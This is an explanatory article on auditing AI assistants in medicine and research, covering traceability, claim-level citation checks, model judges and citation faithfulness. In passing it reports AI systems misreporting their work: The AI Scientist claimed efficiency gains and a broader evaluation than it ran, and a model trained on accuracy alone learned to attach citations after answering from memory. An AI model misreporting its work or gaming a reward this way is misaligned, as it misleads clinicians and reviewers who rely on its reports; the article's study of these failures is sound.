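# How AI assistants in medicine and research can be made auditable

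## What an auditor needs to know about an AI answer

AI assistants are products built on large language models that answer questions, draft text or carry out tasks. Doctors and nurses use them to look up treatments and draft notes. Researchers use them to survey literature, write code and run analyses. People in both fields have long expected that someone who was not present should be able to find out later what a claim is based on and who is responsible for it.

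*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against predefined standards. An AI answer is auditable when it leaves enough evidence, in a form outsiders can access, for an auditor to reach a finding. The auditor checks each claim, meaning one checkable statement, separately. For example, "The drug lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy" contains two claims, and a source may support only one of them.

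### How an assistant produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The picking is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a different answer on a second try. The model stores what it learned in billions of numerical weights, none of which is labelled with the textbook or web page it came from. An assistant that answers from its weights alone therefore has no sources in the ordinary sense. It generates any reference in the same way as the rest of the text, so the cited paper may not exist.

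Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the model writes its answer. In the common design, the developer splits a document collection into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the user's question into a vector in the same way, finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it, and adds the top few to the model's input. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

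Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, a position paper on research agents (assistants that plan and run a long investigation by themselves), point out that cosine similarity does not measure whether a passage supports a claim. A search on "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention X and Y, whether those papers found the effect, refuted it or studied something else. The measure is also symmetric, but a paper can support a claim without the claim supporting the paper. They conclude that the defect is mathematical and that larger models will not fix it. That conclusion is too strong for the assistant as a whole, because the formula only determines which passages are retrieved. The model then processes their full text, and its answer can still report that a passage contradicts the claim. However, a retrieved passage may offer no support for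 the sentence it accompanies.

The finished text doesn't show how the system arrived at each claim. Suppose a clinician asks about a drug dose in kidney disease and gets three fluent sentences. The first paraphrases a guideline passage that the system retrieved, the second applies the guideline to a patient older than any it covers, and the third comes from the model's weights and amounts to a guess. The grammar doesn't distinguish them. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper on health information for the public, Peng and Feng (2026) describe this as a compression problem, in which claims of very different standing take the same rhetorical form, so readers may base their confidence on the presentation.

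### The chart and the notebook

AI assistants are entering two established traditions of record-keeping. In medicine, the patient chart is a running account of care. Each entry carries a date, a time and its author's signature, and a clinician who finds a mistake adds a correction that leaves the original readable. A later reader, such as the next doctor on shift or an expert witness, can reconstruct what the staff knew at each point, what they decided, who decided it and what somebody later amended. The chart is weaker on evidence, since a doctor who writes "start anticoagulation" seldom cites the trial behind the decision. The signature is accepted in place of a citation because a licensed person has taken responsibility for the decision and can answer questions about it.

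The research record consists of a protocol, the raw data, the notebook in which researchers write down what they did each day, and nowadays the analysis code. It lets a later reader work out how a number in a published paper came from the measurements, and ideally repeat the work. It mainly documents method and evidence, but also who did the work and when. In the United States, inventors long used dated notebook pages to show that they had invented something first.

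An assistant's output fits awkwardly into both the patient's chart and the research record. It enters the chart under the signature of a clinician who may not know where a given sentence came from. The signature still shows who is responsible, but it no longer guarantees that the signer did the reasoning. In the research record, the output appears as a paragraph or a script, and the method is missing unless somebody kept the prompts and intermediate steps.

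### Five terms that people run together

Take an assistant that drafts a letter before an operation and tells the patient to stop a blood thinner five days ahead.

*Transparency* means that information is available about the system's design, its data, how it reaches decisions and where people use it. The developer might publish the name of the underlying model and a description of the document collection. That helps a buyer, but it doesn't show whether five days was right for this patient.

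*Explainability* concerns how or why an output came about, in terms a person can understand. The assistant might add that it chose five days because the patient's kidney function is normal. Peng and Feng note that such an explanation need not contain any evidence. It may also lack faithfulness, meaning that it does not reflect what actually produced the answer.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow a claim back to its source, and an output to the versions, inputs and people behind it. Here, clicking "five days" would open the guideline paragraph, and a log would show the model version, the laboratory results in the prompt and the name of the doctor who signed.

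*Legibility* is how far the intended reader can follow that evidence with reasonable effort. A link to the front page of a 200-page document behind a paywall gives what Peng and Feng call nominal traceability. A path to the evidence exists, but a surgeon with four minutes between patients will not have time to follow it.

*Auditability* depends on the whole situation, not only on the AI system. Six months later, an uninvolved reviewer can use the letter, the log and the edition of the guideline in force at the time of the case to determine whether the instruction was right. Verma and colleagues stress that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable in itself, although both qualities help.

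Rasheed and colleagues count a research agent as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them (E_verify ≪ E_generate). The reviewers may use the output, a structured record linking claims to evidence, and the sources. An agent isn't auditable if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece its reasoning together from logs. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring the effort of verification as the average number of minutes an expert needs per claim, over a representative sample.

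Their main example is The AI Scientist, an early system from the company Sakana AI that runs experiments and writes whole papers. In one project, it was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but the new method used 23% more arithmetic operations and 18% more time, and the system still reported improved training efficiency in its manuscript. Independent evaluators spent hours reading the code and logs to establish what had happened. The example also shows that the inequality is loosely stated, because an agent can write a report in minutes and no human will check one in much less time than that. It makes more sense to compare checking time with the time needed to do the research by hand, as Rasheed and colleagues do when they discuss the example.

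### Making things auditable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has argued since the 1990s that organisations have to produce auditability. Verma and colleagues quote his 1996 description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, breaks the process into two steps. People inside an organisation first create what he calls primary traces, such as daybook entries, questionnaires and checklists, which reduce an action to a simple standard form. The organisation then aggregates these traces into an account of its performance, and an auditor can follow the audit trail from that account back to the traces. Organisations that expect an audit reshape their work so that it produces traces. In computing, "audit trail" usually means a time-ordered record of events that nobody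 can alter unnoticed and from which a reviewer can reconstruct a past output.

An AI assistant's retrieved passages, exact prompt and unedited draft exist while the system runs, but they can't be recovered later unless someone arranged beforehand to store them. So someone has to decide, before the assistant is used, what an auditor will be able to know.

Power cautions that a trace always redescribes an action for an institutional purpose, and that people come to treat it as fact whether or not it describes the work accurately. For example, a ticked box marked "reviewed by clinician" shows that someone clicked it, not that anyone read the draft. Yet a hospital that adds up such boxes will soon have a review rate of, say, 98% and treat it as fact.

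This is theory, which Power built from accounting and from cases such as university rankings, and he was not writing about AI. In his retrospective chapter, *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he says critics faulted his original thesis for lacking any mechanism, and he offers the audit-trail model as the answer. He accepts the common complaint that audits can put process above purpose, but he also argues that recording a value can make it visible when it otherwise would not be. The point about timing does not depend on how that argument is resolved.

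### What to ask of a citation

The most visible trace an assistant leaves is a citation, and readers easily give it too much credit. Peng and Feng separate three questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support this specific claim?
3. Is it adequate for the reader's situation and the decision at hand?

A reference list at the end of an answer usually shows only that the sources exist, and it doesn't reliably show even that. To check whether the sources support the answer, an auditor needs a link from each claim to a source, ideally to the passage. Rasheed and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers on reactions with different catalysts or substrates. A reader who checked only that the papers existed would have missed the error. Evaluations of current systems keep finding such mismatches, even when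 the links work.

Whether a source is adequate depends on its study design, date, population and the standing of whoever issued it. A trial in healthy adults may fully support the sentence "the drug was well tolerated" and still be a poor reason to give the drug to a frail 85-year-old. Software cannot easily judge adequacy alone, because it also depends on the decision being made, about which the assistant may have little information.

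Citations cover only part of what an auditor wants to trace. Peng and Feng distinguish five kinds of traceability and suggest ways to measure each.

| Kind | What a reader can find out | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who or what generated, retrieved, reviewed or published the output, and when | Share of outputs with an identifiable source and version |
| Claim | Which source stands behind each assertion | Share of claims with a valid link; independent rating of the match |
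| Evidence | Why the source is relevant and where its limits lie, including design, date, population and retractions | Completeness of these details; whether users understand them |
| Procedure | How the answer came about: retrieval date, model version, processing steps, human review | Share of outputs with an accessible record of these steps |
| Correction | What changed or disappeared, when and why | Accessible version history; whether readers notice corrections |

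Medical charts have long recorded the origin and correction of entries, and research records have long documented evidence and procedure. When an AI assistant writes the text, both also need claim traceability, because they were developed for authors who could say where a sentence came from, and the assistant cannot.

None of the five guarantees that an answer is true. The C2PA standard, for example, attaches a tamper-evident history to a digital file, but a file with a perfect history can still contain a false claim. Peng and Feng's disclosure that OpenAI's Codex assisted with drafting and bibliographic checks is a small example of origin traceability. Readers can learn from it how the paper was made, but not whether the paper is right.

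Peng and Feng assembled the scheme from a targeted reading of the literature, with members of the public in mind, and they state that nobody has validated the model or its measures empirically. It works as a checklist of what a record might hold, but we don't yet know whether a record that holds all five items leads to better decisions.

### Six questions for an audit

For a clinician's or researcher's assistant, these distinctions come down to six things that an auditor needs to establish:

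1. What did the user ask, and what material did the assistant receive?
2. Which sources did the assistant use?
3. Do those sources support the claims in the answer?
4. What assumptions does the answer rest on?
5. What remains unknown?
6. Who checked or changed the result?

A medical case from 2025 shows how little an auditor can do without a record of the AI's answer. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet and then consumed sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later he was in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations caused by chronic bromide exposure. In a report excerpted by the AI Incident Database, his doctors inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They had no conversation log and wrote that they would never know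 for certain what output he received. A clinician's query could be lost in the same way.

Because of that gap, an auditor can check almost nothing on the list. Nobody can tell whether the answer assumed a question about food or about something else, such as cleaning products, because the man's wording is missing. The reply is missing too, so there are no claims to compare with any source. The doctors queried ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, but a new run shows only what the system can produce, and the man's answer would have depended on what he had typed before. A saved log would have shown his wording and the reply, though the answer might still have had no reviewer.

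The research case again comes from The AI Scientist, and there the record survived. The system had planned a cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. The plan named several values of k. Later revisions of the code in effect tested only one, but the manuscript still described the broader evaluation. Rasheed and colleagues, who take the case from an independent evaluation of the system, say this happened because such agents hold their instructions as text early in a long prompt, and that text loses influence as the work goes on.

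An auditor can get much further here. The plan shows what the system set out to do, the code shows what it ran, and comparing the two shows that the manuscript's claim about its own method is false. The unstated assumption is that one value of k can represent the rest, and the results at the other values remain unknown. Systems of this type often include an automated reviewer, but Rasheed and colleagues observe that it tends to work from the same material as the writer and to test whether the paper is consistent with itself. A manuscript can pass that test even if it describes an experiment that never took place.

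## Checking whether cited sources support the claims

A claim-level check compares each statement in an answer with the passage cited for it. A person can do this by hand, but an answer may contain a dozen claims and a guideline may run to several hundred pages, so researchers have automated most of the work. They usually use a second language model, known as a model judge, for the final judgement and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

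### How the check works

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote a sentence about aspirin in pregnancy during a test that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifiable by Construction*. It recommended counselling the patient about 81 mg of aspirin a day, started from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. A check of that sentence goes like this:

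1. Split the answer into claims. Software divides the text into sentences, and a model discards those that assert nothing checkable, such as an admission that the guidelines don't cover the question. The aspirin sentence stays in.
2. Find the citation for each claim. This requires a rule about how much text one citation covers. Zhang and colleagues let a citation cover only the nearest claim sentence before it, so five citations stacked at the end of a paragraph leave most of the paragraph uncovered.
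3. Confirm that the quotation is in the source. Ordinary text matching is enough. It can allow for differences in capitals, dashes and spacing, and for an ellipsis if the fragments around it occur in the right order.
4. Judge whether the quotation supports the whole claim. The passage that Opus 5 quoted covers the drug, the dose and the purpose. The 12 weeks do not appear in it, so the quotation supports the claim only in part.

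Looking up the source also exposes references that don't exist. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) asked nine chatbots six patient questions about general surgery in August 2025, with and without a request for references, and examined the 1,249 references they returned. Five chatbots produced no fabricated or irrelevant references, but 34% of Grok 3's references and 25% of those from DeepSeek's DeepThink mode were fabricated or irrelevant. Some fabricated references had plausible titles or Mayo Clinic web addresses. The researchers also rated the quality of the real references (ChatGPT-5 cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers), but they did not check whether those references supported the claims.

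In medicine, automated checking of claims against their sources started with SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025 as *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. It gathers the web sources that a model cites for a medical question and uses a model to judge whether they support the answer. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, at least half of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. Peng and Feng add that a working link did not guarantee that the source supported the claim, even for models with retrieval.

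Those results are out of date because they concern older models. They also count whole responses, which is stricter than counting individual claims, as later work does. If each claim in a ten-claim answer had a 93% chance of being supported, independently of the rest, only about 48% (0.93¹⁰) of such answers would have every claim supported.

### The claim funnel

Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models from six companies on four US guidelines for heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote three questions for each of 74 guideline subsections, 222 in all. One question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the topic with a patient. Two clinical professionals had reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions generated with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other suggested new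 wording for five.

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same guideline sections, so the quality of the search could not distort the comparison. They had a model choose these sections after reading a short summary of every section. It found the section each question was based on 91.9% of the time and returned about four sections on average, whereas vector search, which ranks sections by cosine similarity, found it 79.7% of the time with five. They then prompted the models to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

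They report three measures:

- Citation coverage is the share of claims that have a citation.
- Verbatim compliance is the share of citations whose quotation passes the text match.
- Claim support is the share of claims, among those with at least one verbatim quotation, that the quotations support in full.

Each measure has a different denominator, which makes it hard to see how many claims pass every step. The claim funnel therefore follows every claim from start to finish and divides by the same total at each step. The unit is a sentence containing at least one checkable claim, so a sentence that makes three points fails if the quotation covers only two.

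| Model | Claims | With a citation (%) | With a verbatim quotation (%) | Fully supported by the quotation (%) | After a new search of the same material (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 581 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
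| GPT-5.4 mini | 433 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 522 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 657 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 724 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 631 | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
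| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verbatim quotation to at least 90% of their claims, and the other three fell below that level. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations match the source. GPT-4.1 mini tends to put its citations at the end of the answer, so its coverage rises from 49.6% to 86.3% if a citation may cover the five preceding claims.

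Among the stronger models, almost all losses occur at the support step, where the quotation supports only part of the claim. Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had a verbatim quotation. The judge found that the quotation contradicted the claim in two cases and gave no support in 118. Nearly every other failure was partial support, usually because the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. For example, GLM-5.2 named two statins with their dose ranges and expected cholesterol reduction, but its quotation included neither the doses nor the percentage, which are the details a prescriber would most want to verify.

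### Claims that the evidence could have supported

Claude Opus 5 wrote 658 claims and attached a verbatim quotation to 645 of them (98.0%). The judge found full support for 244 (37.1%). Zhang and colleagues then took 345 claims whose quotations left out some part of the statement, and had a model search the guideline sections that Opus 5 had been given for passages that would support the whole claim. A text match confirmed that the passages were real. The search succeeded for 316 claims, so the total becomes

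(244 + 316) / 658 = 560 / 658 = 85.1%.

For GPT-5.4, the quotations fully supported 405 of 536 claims (75.6%). The new search found support for 92 more, bringing the total to 497 (92.7%). The gap between the two models is 38.5 percentage points when counting only the evidence they displayed, but falls to 7.6 points when counting all the evidence they had.

The model may therefore have read enough to support a claim even when the evidence shown on screen does not prove it. After the recovery, 98 of Opus 5's claims remain. Thirteen had no verbatim quotation, and 31 included extra detail that was not found in the sections. The other 54 overstated their quotations: 40 made a recommendation stronger, nine widened the group of patients, and five turned an association into a cause. On screen, an overstated claim looks like a recoverable one because both have a real quotation that matches part of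 the sentence. A reader can tell them apart only by opening the guideline, which the quotation was meant to make unnecessary.

The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because DeepSeek V4 Flash did the recovery search, and humans validated the support verdicts but not the recoveries. Finding a suitable passage afterwards also doesn't show that Opus 5 based the claim on it.

Part of the low score comes from the prompt, which asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues changed only that instruction and asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, Opus 5 rose to 54.0%, GPT-5.4 to 88.2% and GPT-5 mini to 88.6%, the best result. The quotations became about a quarter longer. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeat runs with the original prompt, so the headline figure comes from its weakest run.

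Sentence length explains only about 7 points of the 39-point gap between Opus 5's and GPT-5.4's support rates among quoted claims. Long sentences need more evidence, and just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims were at least 35 words long, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long sentences as GPT-5.4, its support rate would have been about 45% instead of 38%. But Opus 5 also trails among sentences of under 25 words, where its quotations fully supported 59.3% of claims, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

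These conditions were also favourable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. A clinician's own questions may have no answer in the guidelines, and a researcher working at the edge of a field will often ask questions that no source can answer conclusively.

### Repairing an answer after the model has written it

If the evidence is often there, an assistant could run its own check and fix the answer before anyone sees it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built such a system for cancer guidelines. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that makes sense by itself, such as "trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". The method has five steps:

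1. The model retrieves guideline passages and writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, it retrieves seven passages afresh and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and tests them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

The user's question also counts as evidence. Otherwise the system would label a patient's age or test result false because no guideline mentions it.

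Vladika and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 215 questions in four sets. They wrote two of the sets themselves, took one from earlier work on neurology, and drew the last from real cases that a tumour board (a meeting of cancer specialists) discussed. In the table, "hallucinations" are invented statements, which are one of several kinds of false fact.

| Question set | Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | False facts detected | Hallucinations detected |
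|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (prostate cancer) | 50 | 20% | 8% | 78% | 50% |
| Test (prostate and breast cancer) | 60 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 38% |
| Tumour board cases | 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 46% | 25% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% | 52% | 0% |

That comes to about 41 better answers and nine worse ones. Most of the rest didn't change, because the system found nothing false in them. An answer could get worse when the search returned less relevant passages or the rewriting introduced an error. In the tumour board cases, 17% of the true facts that the system wrongly flagged became false when it rewrote them.

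In their abstract, Vladika and colleagues report a hallucination detection rate of up to 80% and an answer improvement of up to 50%, but these figures come from different models and different data. The 80% comes from a comparison of open models, separate from the main results, in which Google's medical model MedGemma 27B was tested on the same validation questions that Vladika and colleagues had used to tune their prompts. The 50% improvement comes from GPT-4o on the tumour board cases, where it detected only 25% of the hallucinations. GPT-4o's detection rate was 50% on the validation questions and 38% on the test questions.

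These detection rates are imprecise because hallucinations made up only 1% or 2% of the facts in the validation, test and tumour board sets. Each rate is therefore based on perhaps ten statements or fewer. The tumour board result is weaker still because one medically trained scientist rated those cases under supervision, while four physicians independently rated the test set.

Atomic fact-checking uses around ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer, and it doesn't always improve an answer more than self-criticism does. On AMEGA, an automated benchmark of guideline adherence, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from criticising and revising its own draft. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, gained 4.4 points from fact-checking and 0.8 from self-criticism. Fact-checking also links each fact to a passage, which self-criticism cannot do. On Vladika and colleagues'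 test questions, the system's first choice of passage was right in 75% of cases, and the right passage was among its top three in 91.9%. For someone checking the answer later, these links may be more useful than the modest gain in quality.

### Training a model to support its claims

Repairing unsupported claims takes time on every question. The alternative is to train the model to produce supported claims in the first place, but *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows how easily training can have the opposite effect.

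Chen and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had already learned from examples to search medical sources and cite what it found. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times, a formula scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the formula rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the fabrication rate also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. They count a claim as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its citations support it. They attribute the rise to the model learning to answer from its weights and attach references afterwards, which earned the same reward as careful reading and took less work.

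Their remedy is to give credit for a correct answer only when the citations hold up:

R = r_acc · 1[r_faith > 0] + 0.2 r_valid + 0.5 r_faith + 0.1 r_concise

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 if r_faith is positive and 0 otherwise. The term r_valid rewards searches that return relevant material, and r_concise penalizes searching too often. Without that penalty, the model could keep adding citations until one happened to fit.

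The important term is r_faith. A small separate model estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly each claim follows from the best of its own citations. If every claim scores above 0.7, r_faith is the average score; otherwise it is −0.5. Suppose a correct answer has three claims that score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. Because the third falls short, the accuracy term becomes 0, and the accuracy and faithfulness terms together contribute 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If the third claim had scored 0.80, the average would be 0.88 and the two terms would contribute 1 + 0.44 = 1.44. A single unsupported claim therefore removes all credit for a correct answer, however well the other claims score.

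Training with this formula reduced the fabrication rate to 4.7%, with an accuracy of 75.1%. When only the gate was removed from the formula, the fabrication rate was 12.8%. GPT-4o, using the same search tools, had a fabrication rate of 8.8% and a much higher accuracy of 84.3%.

The experiment isolates the effect of the reward, because the same model went through both kinds of training. It doesn't show that large commercial models behave the same way. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, but they tested no model with 70 billion or more. Their accuracy questions came from medical examinations and similar benchmarks. They also acknowledge that the score can miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. Although they use the term "faithfulness", the formula rewards answers whose claims are supported, and they say the method cannot ensure that the cited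 passage influenced the answer.

### How far to trust a model judge

Almost every number above depends on a model's verdict. To find out whether such verdicts are any good, researchers compare them with those of people, usually through Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 pairs of claim and quotation as full, partial or no support. The first agreed with the judge on 64 pairs (p_o = 0.914), and chance alone would have produced 0.396, so κ = 0.518 / 0.604 = 0.858. The other reached 0.810. The two people agreed with each other at 0.853, so by this measure the judge was about as consistent with them as they were with each other. Both of them were authors of the paper,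 however, and 70 pairs is a small sample.

Both people confirmed all 30 pairs that the judge had marked as fully supported. Whenever they disagreed with the judge, they rated the support higher. So a pass from this judge is more reliable than a fail, and the true support rates are probably a little higher than those in the funnel.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether sources supported the claims citing them, and had two physicians check 300 of those claims, 150 from the model trained only on correct answers and 150 from the final model. The physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of the claims (κ = 0.82). They found 29.9% of the first model's claims unsupported and 5.2% of the final model's, which confirms a large difference. The exact rates deserve less weight, because the sample deliberately over-represented claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged. Its rates should therefore be well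 above those for all claims, but they aren't. Chen and colleagues advise relying only on the direction and rough size of the gap.

Most of the disagreement concerned claims that require one medical inference beyond the source. In one example, the source advises against a drug if the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the claim is that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter reading has some merit, because a drug can be ruled out below 30 and still need a lower dose at 50, so the source alone doesn't establish that a patient at 72 can take the full dose. The physicians were filling the gap from their own knowledge, which is good medical practice but leaves the inference undocumented. A sensible check would put these claims in a separate category and require the assistant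 to state the inference, so that a reviewer can accept or reject it.

The measured rate of support also depends on which model acts as judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash with Grok 4.3, the share of GPT-5.4's quoted claims judged fully supported fell from 76.9% to 64.1%, and Opus 5's fell from 37.8% to 29.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's share fell by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4 stayed far ahead of Opus 5 under every judge, so comparisons within one test are fairly safe. A vendor's claim that "90% of statements are supported" means little unless the buyer knows which judge was used and what instructions it was given.

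DeepSeek V4 Flash was both a judge and one of the fourteen models evaluated. The other judges' results showed no sign that it had favoured its own answers, but it had also selected which sentences counted as claims, and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out bias in that step.

Model judges can also be too lenient. In Vladika and colleagues' system, GPT-4o missed about half of the false facts on every set except the one used for tuning. Instructions may explain some of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' judge, which was told to choose the less favourable verdict when it could not decide. When Vladika and colleagues added worked examples to their prompts, the share of false facts detected rose from 44% to 78%, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 61%. A developer has to choose between missing more errors and raising more false alarms, and an auditor needs to know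 which the developer chose.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. Vladika and colleagues' four physicians all agreed in 85% of cases, yet their kappa, in a version for several raters, was only 0.16. Nearly every verdict they rated was correct, so the agreement expected by chance was already very high, leaving little room for agreement beyond chance. Vladika and colleagues reasonably call the low value an artefact, but this also means that it can't show whether the physicians would agree on the rare errors.

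### When the library is old or incomplete

A claim-level check compares each claim only with its source. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fully supported claim may still be wrong, incomplete or unsafe, for instance because the source is out of date. Their four guidelines range from 2019 to 2026, and the oldest supplied 75 of the 222 questions. An assistant that quotes the 2019 text word for word passes every step, even if a later guideline has changed the advice.

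OpenEvidence is a widely used assistant for clinicians that answers questions with references to the medical literature. In Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, clinicians rated it against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It came out ahead on source quality and verifiability in the sensitivity analyses, including one limited to OpenEvidence users. Vishwanath and colleagues found the opposite for overall performance, with general models ahead at every stage of their evaluation. Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026), in *Promise or Precaution*, suggest that the two evaluations differ in how they put questions to OpenEvidence and how they matched raters to specialties. Verifiability ratings record clinicians' impressions of the answers, so they can't replace a count of how many claims the cited passages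 support.

Both evaluations used questions from the United States. In June and July 2025, Benjamin and colleagues had 11 clinicians in six countries enter ten standard cases into OpenEvidence, starting each with their hospital and country. The clinicians rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but most of the references came from the United States and none from the Global South. An answer on acute coronary syndrome for a Canadian clinician left out the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines, and searches from countries in the Global South returned older evidence. For a child with fever in Kenya, OpenEvidence did not list malaria as a possible diagnosis.

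The study is small and exploratory. Three of the eleven raters worked in the United States and four in Taiwan. OpenEvidence also changes continually, so the same searches might give different results now. Clinicians inside and outside the United States did not differ significantly on whether the references suited the case. However, references can be relevant, real and correctly quoted but still come from literature that is unsuitable for the patient.

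Omitting malaria is also an error that claim-level checking cannot catch, because there is no claim to check. To find an omission, a reviewer has to work out from the case what a good answer would contain. Chen and colleagues did this for 800 questions. Three physicians listed the claims that a sound summary of the evidence should include, and each model received a score that combined precision (how many of its claims were on the list) with recall (how much of the list it covered). The model trained only on correct answers scored 58.7 out of 100, and the final model scored 82.6. The physicians drew up their lists from documents in the same library that the models searched, so the lists would also have omitted any guideline that the library lacked.

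## Whether citations and explanations reflect how the answer was produced

A citation can point to a real passage that supports every part of a claim, even though the model did not use that passage to produce the claim. Suppose a clinician asks an assistant for the starting dose of a common drug. The model may generate the figure from its weights, because the figure appeared many times in its training data, and then attach a retrieved passage that happens to agree. This answer would pass a claim-level check. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that source to generate it. Researchers call attaching a source afterwards post-rationalization.

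Faithfulness matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a particular dose is right, because a guideline paragraph that states the dose confirms it however the model arrived at it. It matters more to someone who wants to predict the next answer. If a hospital replaces a guideline with a new edition that halves the dose, an assistant that takes its figures from the library will change its answer, but one that takes them from its weights may repeat the old dose and cite the new edition. Someone investigating a wrong answer also needs to know whether to correct the library or replace the model.

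### Changing the source to see whether the answer follows

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where models' claims came from by altering the sources. They gave small open models factual questions with five retrieved passages each and looked for a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original value, it had answered from memory, meaning from its weights.

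| Model | Claims answered from memory | Of these, claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models included citations about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so a citation does not help readers tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

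The rates depend heavily on how far the false value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Some of these claims may therefore come from a model that uses its passages except when they conflict too sharply with its training, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. In medicine that can be the right behaviour, because an assistant shouldn't pass on a typing error that turns 5 mg into 500 mg.

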